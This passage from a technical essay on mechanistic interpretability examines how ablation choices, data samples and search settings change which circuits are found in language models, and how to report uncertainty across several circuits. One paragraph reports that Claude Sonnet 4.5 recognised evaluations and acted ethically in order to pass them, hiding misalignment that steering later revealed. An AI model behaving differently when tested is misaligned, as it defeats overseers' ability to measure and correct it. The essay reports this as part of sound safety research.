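The same capital-city experiment shows how much the type of ablation can matter. Zeroing the twelve neurons cut the right answer's lead by 27%, but giving them their values from other questions made no meaningful difference. Without the second test, the group would have looked convincing, because zeroing twelve random neurons had no effect, the chosen neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to the group's effect, and zeroing the same group on ten new questions cut the lead by 24%.

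An analyst who defines the behaviour by what happens when she sets neurons to zero would want these neurons in the explanation, but she would have no reason to include them if she instead replaced their activations with values from other questions.

The two kinds of ablation sometimes agree. For the two-step questions, Yavuz also selected neurons in Qwen3-1.7B that had a strong effect when zeroed. Zeroing them reduced the right answer's lead by about 1.31 times its original size, enough to reverse it, and replacing their values with values from other questions reduced it by about 1.37 times. An analyst has to run both tests to find out whether the choice of ablation matters.

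The choice of ablation affects searches over edges too. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI several times with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it examined the attention heads within each layer. This order is arbitrary because the heads in a layer work in parallel. When the researchers replaced activations with those from another input, 29% of the edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them (174 of 608). When they replaced activations with zero, 4% did (302 of 6,951).

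Researchers must also decide which edges to ablate. Some ablate every edge outside the circuit. Others keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, which lets information flow along edges that the search did not select. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares the two approaches on the same circuits and finds that the second can raise accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, so a circuit could easily pass under one approach and fail under the other.

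### Samples and search settings

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measures how much circuits change with the data sample and the search settings. The researchers studied IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, a task in which the model must complete a year so that it is later than one in the prompt. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

To simulate having a different sample, they made 100 new datasets by sampling examples from the original at random with replacement, then reran the search on each. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. The overlap was 0.790 with newly generated prompts and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts.

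Results vary widely around these averages. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, every resampled dataset gave the same circuit. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, the average overlap was only 0.33. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8.

The instability comes partly from the network and partly from the method. The exact effect of each GPT-2 edge varied across inputs, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. EAP's estimates varied more, with a standard deviation often larger than the mean. Many edges lie close to the cut-off for inclusion, so small changes in their average scores can move them into or out of the circuit.

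Settings can matter even more. On Greater-Than, two configurations of the same method found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the instruction-trained Llama. The circuits shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086), yet each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so a requirement on the error rate would barely distinguish them. On IOI, two other configurations found circuits with an overlap of 0.071, but this is weaker evidence because both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts.

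The researchers point out that unstable results do not prove that several explanations are correct, because some of the variation could disappear with more data or better estimates. Conversely, a method that always returns the same circuit might be overlooking an equally good alternative.

### No rule for when to stop

An analyst might try to avoid these choices by imposing every constraint she can think of. The maximum entropy method allows any number of constraints, and each one lowers the entropy or leaves it unchanged. If the constraints are exact, the entropy is log N, where N is the number of circuits that satisfy all of them.

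With no constraints, every subset of GPT-2's 32,491 edges is equally likely. The entropy is 32,491 × log 2, or about 22,521, and every edge has a probability of one half. At the other extreme, the constraints could require the circuit to reproduce the model's exact probability for every word after every possible input. The full network always passes this test, and it is almost certainly the only circuit that does, unless some edges have no effect at all. If it is the only one, the entropy is zero and every edge has a probability of 1.

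Neither distribution explains the network, because the first contains no information about it and the second only restates its behavior. A useful explanation must allow some differences from the full model, and Jaynes's principle does not determine which ones.

The choice of constraints can reverse a conclusion as well as make it more certain. Suppose four circuits choose the right name in sentences that repeat the second name, and two of them contain a certain edge. Maximum entropy gives the edge a probability of one half. If the analyst also requires the right name in sentences that repeat the first name, only the two circuits with the edge might pass, which would raise its probability to 1. If she instead adds a requirement to match the full distribution of words, only the two circuits without the edge might pass, which would lower its probability to 0.

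The full model satisfies both constraints, so she can't reject either as false. Each lowers the entropy from log 4 to log 2, so she can't decide between them by choosing the one that gives the lowest entropy, as in minimax entropy. If she imposes both, no small circuit is left.

Statistical stopping rules, such as the one based on description length, test whether the data justify another constraint. This test is useful for 20,000 throws of a die, because some patterns in the record arose by chance. But a network's outputs are repeatable, and the analyst can generate as many as she wants. With enough prompts, she can establish even a tiny difference between a circuit and the full model. The rules don't determine whether that difference matters, which depends on why she wants the explanation.

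Jaynes's test, which treats a failed prediction as a sign of a missing constraint, has the same limitation. Any circuit smaller than the full network will fail some prediction, so the test will always indicate a missing constraint.

### Training data, deployment and interventions

Taking the inputs from the model's training data, which shaped the network, does not remove the arbitrariness. The training data cover everything the model learned to do, and a circuit that matched the model on all of it would have to include most of the network. If the analyst selects only the IOI sentences, she again has to decide what counts as one. An average over all the training data would also give almost no weight to rare behaviour. If a circuit fails completely on one prompt in a million, its average error rises by only 0.000001, even if those prompts are the dangerous ones.

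*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers a small test of this idea. Besides the sets of rare and common words, the researchers made a set in which each word appeared in proportion to its frequency in the training data. Circuits from this set did not differ significantly from the others. However, the prompts were random sequences of words, so they resembled the training data only in word frequency, and real text might give different results.

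Using the intended deployment is more promising, because it connects the inputs to a purpose. If a company wants to know how its customer-service model handles refunds, it has good reason to test the model on refund requests. But deployment changes, and circuits can be sensitive to changes that seem minor. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* tested Qwen2.5-7B on lists of which object was in which box, each followed by a question about what one of the boxes contained. A circuit found using questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A developer who expected only short lists in deployment could therefore be badly wrong about how the model handles long ones.

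Deployment is an even weaker guide for safety claims, because the users who matter most may be looking for inputs the developer did not expect.

The training data and deployment can't determine how to ablate the rest of the network, because both involve only the intact model. For example, users don't run GPT-2 with 97% of its edges ablated. Data and deployment also don't determine the measure of success or the acceptable error, although a clear purpose may help in choosing those.

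A third option is to add the results of interventions as constraints. Interventions can separate circuits that agree on every ordinary input. Wang and colleagues, for example, used altered sentences to separate two interpretations of the same heads. But interventions also give the analyst many more choices. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLPs, so she could ablate about 9 × 10^46 different sets of them, and for each set she would have to choose inputs and replacement activations.

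Different interventions can also lead to different conclusions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether edges found only with words of a certain frequency were specialised for those words. When the researchers replaced ablated activations with ones from another input, these edges helped slightly more with their own words than with others, and the difference was statistically significant in every model. With average activations, the difference was not significant in any model. With zeros, it almost disappeared, and it changed direction in two of the five models, though zeroing damaged the larger models so much that this comparison is less informative. The researchers reasonably attribute the original difference to the type of ablation. An analyst who used only activations from another input and imposed the result as a constraint would have built the artefact into her distribution.

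The circuit also depends on the strength of the intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* corrupted GPT-2's inputs with random noise at nine strengths, from 0.01 to 5, and found that the circuit changed with the strength of the noise. The overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2. The paper describes changing the noise as changing the experimental question, because the parts of a network that respond to a small disturbance may differ from those that respond to a large one.

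Activations from real inputs are a better default than zero for testing what information a component carries, because they are values the component actually takes, and zero often is not. The analyst still has to choose which other inputs to use, and in Yavuz's experiments that choice determined what the test could detect. Using values from other capital questions can show whether neurons distinguish one capital from another, but not whether they help the model recognise that the question is about capitals.

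### Why repeated searches are not random draws

Even after choosing the constraints, an analyst could not calculate the maximum entropy distribution by listing the circuits of GPT-2 small. The model has about 5.7 trillion circuits with exactly three edges, and testing a thousand per second would take about 180 years. Most known IOI circuits contain hundreds of edges.

Running a search many times and treating the results as a sample would favour the circuits that the search finds more easily, for reasons unrelated to entropy. For example, suppose a behaviour requires either edge a, or edges b and c together. A search starts with all three edges and examines them in random order, removing each one if the behaviour survives without it.

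If the search examines a first, it removes a and must then keep b and c. If it examines b or c first, it removes that edge and keeps only a. It therefore finds the circuit {a} two thirds of the time and {b, c} one third of the time. The table compares these frequencies with two maximum entropy distributions.

| Method | Probability that the circuit contains a |
|---|---|
| Repeated searches | 2/3 |
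| Maximum entropy over minimal circuits | 1/2 |
| Maximum entropy over all working circuits | 4/5 |

The last figure is 4/5 because five of the eight possible subsets work, and four of those five contain a. Running the search a million times would give a very precise estimate of 2/3, which matches neither maximum entropy answer.

ACDC similarly removes edges one at a time if the output barely changes. When Chen and colleagues randomize the order of attention heads, the probability of each circuit therefore depends on how many orders lead to it. Methods that adjust all the edges together are also more likely to find some circuits than others. Chen and colleagues' penalty for overlap led to circuits that random restarts had missed or rarely reached, but nothing suggests that it found them in equal proportions.

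Counts across different methods have the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, collected while varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in at least one circuit. One edge, from the second-to-last MLP to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, and only seven edges appeared in more than 80%.

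This is useful evidence that some edges matter under many settings. But 91.5% is a share of the settings the researchers chose, and it would change if they added more settings of one kind. The edges that never appeared should not all be assigned a probability of zero, because the methods were designed to return small circuits and would leave out most edges that contribute little.

The researchers suggest that circuits from resampled datasets could serve as a first approximation to a posterior distribution over circuits. This seems reasonable if the uncertainty comes from having too few prompts, but it works less well when several circuits fit perfectly. If two circuits are equally good and the method always picks the same one, resampling will return that circuit every time, and the other will seem to have zero probability. The identical circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 could be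 a case of this, or there could be only one good circuit, and resampling alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

A proper sampler is possible in principle. It could start from a matching circuit, repeatedly propose adding or removing one random edge, and accept the change only if the new circuit still matches. If such steps can lead from any matching circuit to any other, the sampler will eventually visit them all equally often, as maximum entropy requires under exact constraints. Pakman and colleagues used a related method on networks with 76,000 two-valued weights, so the number of edges in GPT-2 small does not by itself rule this out.

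Each step, however, would require running GPT-2 on every test prompt. Chen and colleagues found that a circuit that works alone can fail when thousands of other edges are present, so two good circuits may be separated by combinations that do not work, and the sampler could get stuck at one of them. Unless the analyst limited the size of the circuits, the sampler would probably draw mostly large ones full of harmless edges. She would have to choose that limit, the prompts, the measure of success and the type of ablation before sampling.

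## Other ways to report several circuits

An analyst who cannot justify a particular constraint can still report more than one circuit. She can count how often each edge appears, calculate a Bayesian posterior, list the circuits that match, or give a range of probabilities instead of a single distribution. These methods also require choices, and the numbers they produce mean different things.

### Edges that survive pruning

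Parekh's method, CIRCUS, starts from an attribution graph, which traces how a model arrived at its answer to one prompt. Most of the graph's nodes are features, and each edge is weighted by the direct effect of one node on another. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers keep only the most influential part. One threshold sets how much of the total influence the remaining nodes must account for, and another does the same for edges.

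Parekh prunes the same graph under B different pairs of thresholds and gives each edge e a score:

s(e) = (number of pruned graphs that contain e) / B

Edges with a score of 1 form the core. Edges that score at least 0.5 but less than 1 are "contingent", and Parekh suggests reporting them as possible alternative pathways. Anything below 0.5 counts as noise.

If every looser setting of the thresholds keeps everything that the strictest one keeps, the core is just the strictest graph. Parekh therefore moves the two thresholds in opposite directions, so that one setting keeps few nodes but many of their edges and another does the reverse.

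The main evaluation used nine such settings on short factual prompts. In the table, one set of edges counts as better than another of the same size if it retains more of the graph's total influence.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 50 | 20 |
| Influence retained by the core | 81% | 89% |
| Prompts where the core beats the top-ranked edges | 47 | 19 |
| Prompts where the core beats random edges | 37 | 20 |
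| Prompts where the core equals one of the nine graphs | 8 | 0 |

The random edges came from the nine pruned graphs combined. On 13 Gemma prompts, the core did no better than these edges. Influence is also a property of the graph, so retaining it doesn't prove that the core matters to the model's computation.

A causal test on 20 prompts is better evidence. Parekh copied the activations of the core's nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4 for the core, 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes of similar influence. Copying every node in the combined graph gave a shift of 34.2, so the core's shift was 57% as large.

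The scores are not posterior probabilities, because Parekh does not start from a prior or measure how well each candidate circuit predicts data. An edge that survives five of nine settings scores 0.56. If the analyst adds nine stricter settings and the edge survives none of them, its score falls to 0.28 and it counts as noise, although she has learned nothing new about the model. CIRCUS adapts a statistical method called stability selection, but loses that method's guarantee against false positives because the settings are a fixed list rather than a random sample. A mistaken edge in the original graph could also survive every pruning.

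Keeping only the edges that all circuits share can also discard much of a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared circuits found with five sets of words. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five sets recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while the edges common to at least three recovered nearly all of it. We would expect this if the model can use either of two edges, since different searches would keep different ones and neither would appear every time.

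### Resampling the prompts

CIRCUS varies the thresholds on a fixed prompt, whereas bootstrapping repeats the search on resampled prompts. The analyst can then report an interval for the circuit's accuracy and the share of runs that include each edge. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* recommends using at least 100 resamples and adding a caveat to any circuit that doesn't meet its tentative standard for stability.

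The average overlap between runs can be the same for two stable circuits as for one circuit whose edges vary from run to run. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs return one circuit and the other 50 return a second circuit that shares no edges with the first. The average overlap is about 0.5, as it would be if every pair of runs shared half their edges. The analyst should therefore plot all the overlaps to tell these cases apart. For GPT-2 small, such plots sometimes had several peaks. The researchers say this is consistent with several distinct circuits, though a few borderline edges could also cause it.

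Some methods are far more repeatable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) looks for circuits in image classifiers, using 1,000 random deletions from the set of example images in each run. Across 40 runs with different random seeds on each of 100 image classes, the average overlap was 0.973. This makes the result of a single run less arbitrary, but a repeatable search can still miss other circuits that match the behaviour equally well.

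### A posterior with a preference for simple circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* suggest Bayesian circuit discovery as future work. The four-circuit example shows how it would differ from maximum entropy. Circuits A and B passed all ten tests, C failed one and D failed two. Suppose exactly one circuit is right, and the analyst thinks that ablation makes even the right circuit fail 5% of tests. Each failure then multiplies a circuit's probability by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, relative to a pass. If the four circuits start equally likely, A and B end with probabilities of 0.487 each, C with 0.026 and D with 0.001.

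Maximum entropy with an expected error of 0.05 gave A and B probabilities of only 0.321 each, and D 0.143. A Bayesian would get those figures only if she thought the right circuit fails 40% of tests. The gap would widen with more data at the same error rates. After 100 tests, the posterior probabilities of C and D would be close to zero, while the maximum entropy distribution would stay the same.

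The prior can also include a preference for simple circuits. If each additional edge halves a circuit's prior probability, then A, with 20 edges, has eight times the prior probability of B, with 23. Maximum entropy with a constraint on the expected number of edges gives a distribution of the same exponential form, but the user specifies the average number of edges instead of the strength of the preference.

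Bayesian statistics can favour simplicity automatically. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) studies sequences in which each symbol depends on either a few or many earlier symbols. A complex rule can produce the same sequences as a simple one, but it spreads its probability over many more possible sequences. So when the data come from a simple rule, the posterior favours the simple rule even if the two kinds had equal prior probability.

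This doesn't help with circuits. Suppose the analyst gives every circuit size the same prior probability and divides it equally among the circuits of that size. Only one circuit in GPT-2 small has all 32,491 edges, and it matches the model perfectly, while almost every circuit with 1,000 edges fails to match it. The posterior would therefore favour the full network or something close to it. An analyst who wants small circuits has to build that preference into the prior and justify it.

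### Reports without a single distribution

The most cautious option is to list every circuit that meets the standard, without assigning probabilities. Rashomon sets do this for whole models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) sets the tolerance relative to the best observed loss. For circuits the tolerance has to be absolute, because the full network has zero error and any tolerance relative to that would also be zero. In the four-circuit example, a tolerance of zero gives A and B, and a tolerance of 0.1 adds C.

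Listing the circuits shows disagreements that averaging them would hide. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites work by Brunet and colleagues, who found models with nearly identical accuracy whose explanations assigned opposite effects to the same feature. Averaging those effects might suggest that the feature does nothing.

The analyst can use a complete list of matching circuits to work out which edges appear in all of them, some of them or none. She doesn't need a reference measure for this, but she does need one to describe how large the set is. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) gives a standard definition of relative size as the volume of the accurate models divided by the volume of all the models considered. Volume depends on how one describes the models, as in the two-weight network.

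The larger problem is that nobody has a complete list of matching circuits for a language model. The searches by Chen and colleagues can prove that several circuits with little overlap exist, but they can't prove that an edge belongs to every matching circuit. Yavuz could check every subset only because each group of neurons was small.

An analyst who accepts some constraints but not the maximum entropy principle can report all the distributions that satisfy them. With an expected error of 0.05, A and B can each have a probability anywhere from 0 to 0.75, while C can have up to 0.5 and D up to 0.25. These ranges are wide, but the total probability of A and B must be between 0.5 and 0.75. Under this constraint, then, the right circuit is at least as likely to be A or B as it is to be C or D.

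The same approach works for disagreements about the reference measure. In the earlier example with algorithms P and Q, three ways of counting gave P probabilities of 2/5, 1/2 and 5/8. Reporting the range from 0.4 to 0.625 is more honest than picking one value. If a decision would be the same anywhere in that range, it doesn't depend on which of the three measures is used.

| Method | What the analyst chooses | What the result means |
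|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | Candidates, reference measure, constraints | The most spread-out probabilities the constraints allow |
| CIRCUS | Pruning thresholds | How often an edge survives those thresholds |
| Bootstrap | Prompts, search method | How far the result depends on the sample of prompts |
| Bayesian posterior | Candidates, prior, a model of how tests fail | Degrees of belief after the tests |
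| Matching set | Candidates, tolerance | Which candidates pass |
| Set of distributions | Candidates, constraints | Every probability the constraints allow |

### When different circuits are one mechanism

Most of these methods treat circuits with different edges as different candidates. When such circuits compute the same thing, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

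Its main test starts with the edges shared by all five sets of words. The researchers add the edges found for only one set, then measure how much accuracy improves on that set and on the others. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other sets divided by the gain on the set the edges came from. A value of 1 means the edges help the other sets as much, on average, as their own, and a value near 0 means they are specialised.

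In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own words and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest transfer efficiency among the five models was 81%. In the small networks that the researchers had trained to follow two different rules, it was about −6%, so the edges for one rule did not help with the other.

An analyst could use this test to decide which candidates to merge. But the paper acknowledges that edges would also transfer well if the model had several independent pathways that did the same job, and that the researchers did not ablate several circuits together to rule this out. Whether such pathways exist would matter to anyone trying to disable the behaviour.

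*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) formally defines equivalence between interpretations. An implementation of an interpretation is any circuit that the interpretation describes accurately under some permitted mapping from the circuit's activations to the interpretation's variables. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, and approximately equivalent if every implementation of either one is close to some implementation of the other.

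Sun and Toneva also propose an algorithm that compares two models without requiring anyone to know what either of them computes. It creates variants of each model by changing components outside the relevant circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then asks whether a variant of the first model is closer to another variant of the first model than to a variant of the second. Two variants are close if a linear transformation of one's activations reproduces the other's. The algorithm repeats the comparison starting from the second model and calculates

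congruity = 1 − |r₁ + r₂ − 1|

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of comparisons in which a variant was closer to its own family. If the models work in the same way, each share should be about one half, and congruity is about 1. If they work differently, both shares approach 1 and congruity approaches 0.

The researchers tried this on a task where they knew the answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs as transformers, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

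For IOI, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models because earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

These experiments compare different models or different tasks, so they don't show that the method can determine whether two circuits in one network are equivalent. The definition also depends on the level of detail. If the interpretation is the circuit itself, with only one permitted mapping, it has a single implementation. Every circuit implements an interpretation that treats the whole model as one step and permits any mapping. The score of 0.43 is hard to interpret for the same reason, because whether two sorting methods count as one mechanism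 depends on what the analyst wants to know.

Merging candidates also changes the distribution. If A and B are one mechanism, merging them leaves three candidates. With an expected error of 0.05, the merged candidate gets a probability of 0.616, which is close to the 0.643 that A and B had together before, but there is no longer a question of whether A or B is right.

### When one circuit is enough

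Some researchers think that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute that was partly about whether usefulness is enough. Makelov and colleagues had warned that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other arguments, that such an explanation still lets researchers predict and control the model.

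In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it judges its work by "proxy tasks", which are measurable tasks where success should indicate progress towards a real safety goal. The team no longer aims for complete reverse-engineering.

The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. The company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on its existing tests, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Simple steering worked better in this case than more complex methods, and the paper uses it to argue for choosing research by its results on such tasks.

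Finding some misalignment was enough to show that the 0% was misleading, so nobody had to prove that this direction was the only one involved. If the rate had stayed at 0%, the model might still have recognised the tests in some other way, so one circuit would not have been enough to rule out a problem.

Prediction and control are also limited to certain inputs. Yavuz's groups of neurons had similar effects when the same question was rephrased but much weaker effects on other questions. Anyone who claims that a circuit predicts and controls a model should therefore say on which inputs. A critic who replied to the DeepMind post worried more broadly that choosing projects by expected impact steers researchers away from the curiosity that leads to major discoveries. The DeepMind team does not say that more ambitious work should stop.

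### What a report should contain

A reader should be able to recalculate the distribution under different assumptions. The table shows what a report on the four circuits would need to include.

| Item | Four-circuit example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis space (the list of candidates) | Circuits A to D, assuming that exactly one is right |
| Reference measure | Equal weight for each circuit |
| Constraint | Expected error of 0.05, chosen by the analyst |
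| Evidence | Errors of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on ten inputs, with the type of ablation |
| Joint distribution | 9/28, 9/28, 6/28 and 4/28, with the edges of each circuit |
| Entropy | 1.93 bits, out of a maximum of 2 |
| Other constraints | A has 1/2 if the expected error is 0, and 1/4 if it is 0.075 |

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms have base 2, so two equally likely candidates have an entropy of one bit. The figure of 1.93 shows that the constraint barely narrowed the list. The last row shows that A's probability depends heavily on a number the analyst chose.

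It may be tempting to publish only the inclusion probability of each edge, which is the total probability of all the circuits that contain it. That would be much shorter, but it leaves out how the edges go together. Edges 1 and 2 each have an inclusion probability of one half in all three of these distributions:

| Relation between the edges | Neither | Only 1 | Only 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
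| One or the other, never both | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Always together | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Suppose a developer monitors each edge. The probability that the right circuit contains at least one monitored edge is 1 in the first case, 3/4 in the second and 1/2 in the third. Maximum entropy can't recover which case holds from the inclusion probabilities alone. If they are its only constraints and all combinations of edges start with equal weight, it returns the independent case.

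CIRCUS scores have the same limitation. Two contingent edges that each survive half the settings could replace each other or occur together, and a reader would need the pruned graphs to tell which.

Publishing a probability for every pair of edges would be impractical because GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs, and these probabilities could still miss patterns that involve three or more edges. The analyst can publish each circuit with its probability if the list of circuits is short. If there are too many to list, she could publish a large random sample of circuits from the distribution, which readers can use to estimate the probability of any combination of edges.

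### Choosing the next experiment

A joint distribution can also help the analyst decide what to test next, as the simulated inactivation did for the two regimes in the model of the rat's midbrain. She could run the four circuits on many new sentences and look for sentences on which their outputs differ. Running the full model on one of these would show which circuits match the model's output.

Suppose for simplicity that each test has two possible results and that each circuit definitely predicts one of them. If the probability of one result is q, the expected fall in entropy is

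−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

This is highest, at one bit, when both results are equally likely. The table compares four tests under two of the constraints.

| The test separates | Expected error of 0.05 | Expected error of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A and C from B and D | 0.996 bits | 1 bit |
| A and B from C and D | 0.940 bits | 0 bits |
| A from the rest | 0.906 bits | 1 bit |
| D from the rest | 0.592 bits | 0 bits |

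A test that separates A and C from B and D is a good choice under either constraint, so the analyst can run it without deciding which constraint is right. The order of the next two tests depends on the constraint.

The choice of test also depends on how reliable each test is and how much effort it takes. If the first test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, it yields only 0.529 bits under the expected error of 0.05, less than a perfectly reliable test of D. A test that yields fewer bits may still be better if it bears directly on a decision, such as where to put a monitor.

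AI agents already do a less formal version of this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that studies one component of a circuit at a time. In each round it analyses the latest results, lists three to five hypotheses and proposes the next experiments. If it also assigned probabilities to the hypotheses, it could rank the experiments by how much information each is expected to provide.

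When that calculation is too hard, a simulation may be enough. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) uses a language model to suggest four interventions on a system of causes and effects. It tries each one on a copy of the program that is learning the system, and estimates the information gained by how much the copy's predictions improve.

These calculations cover only the listed candidates. If the full model agrees with A and C, the probability of A rises from 0.321 to 0.6, even if the right circuit is not on the list.
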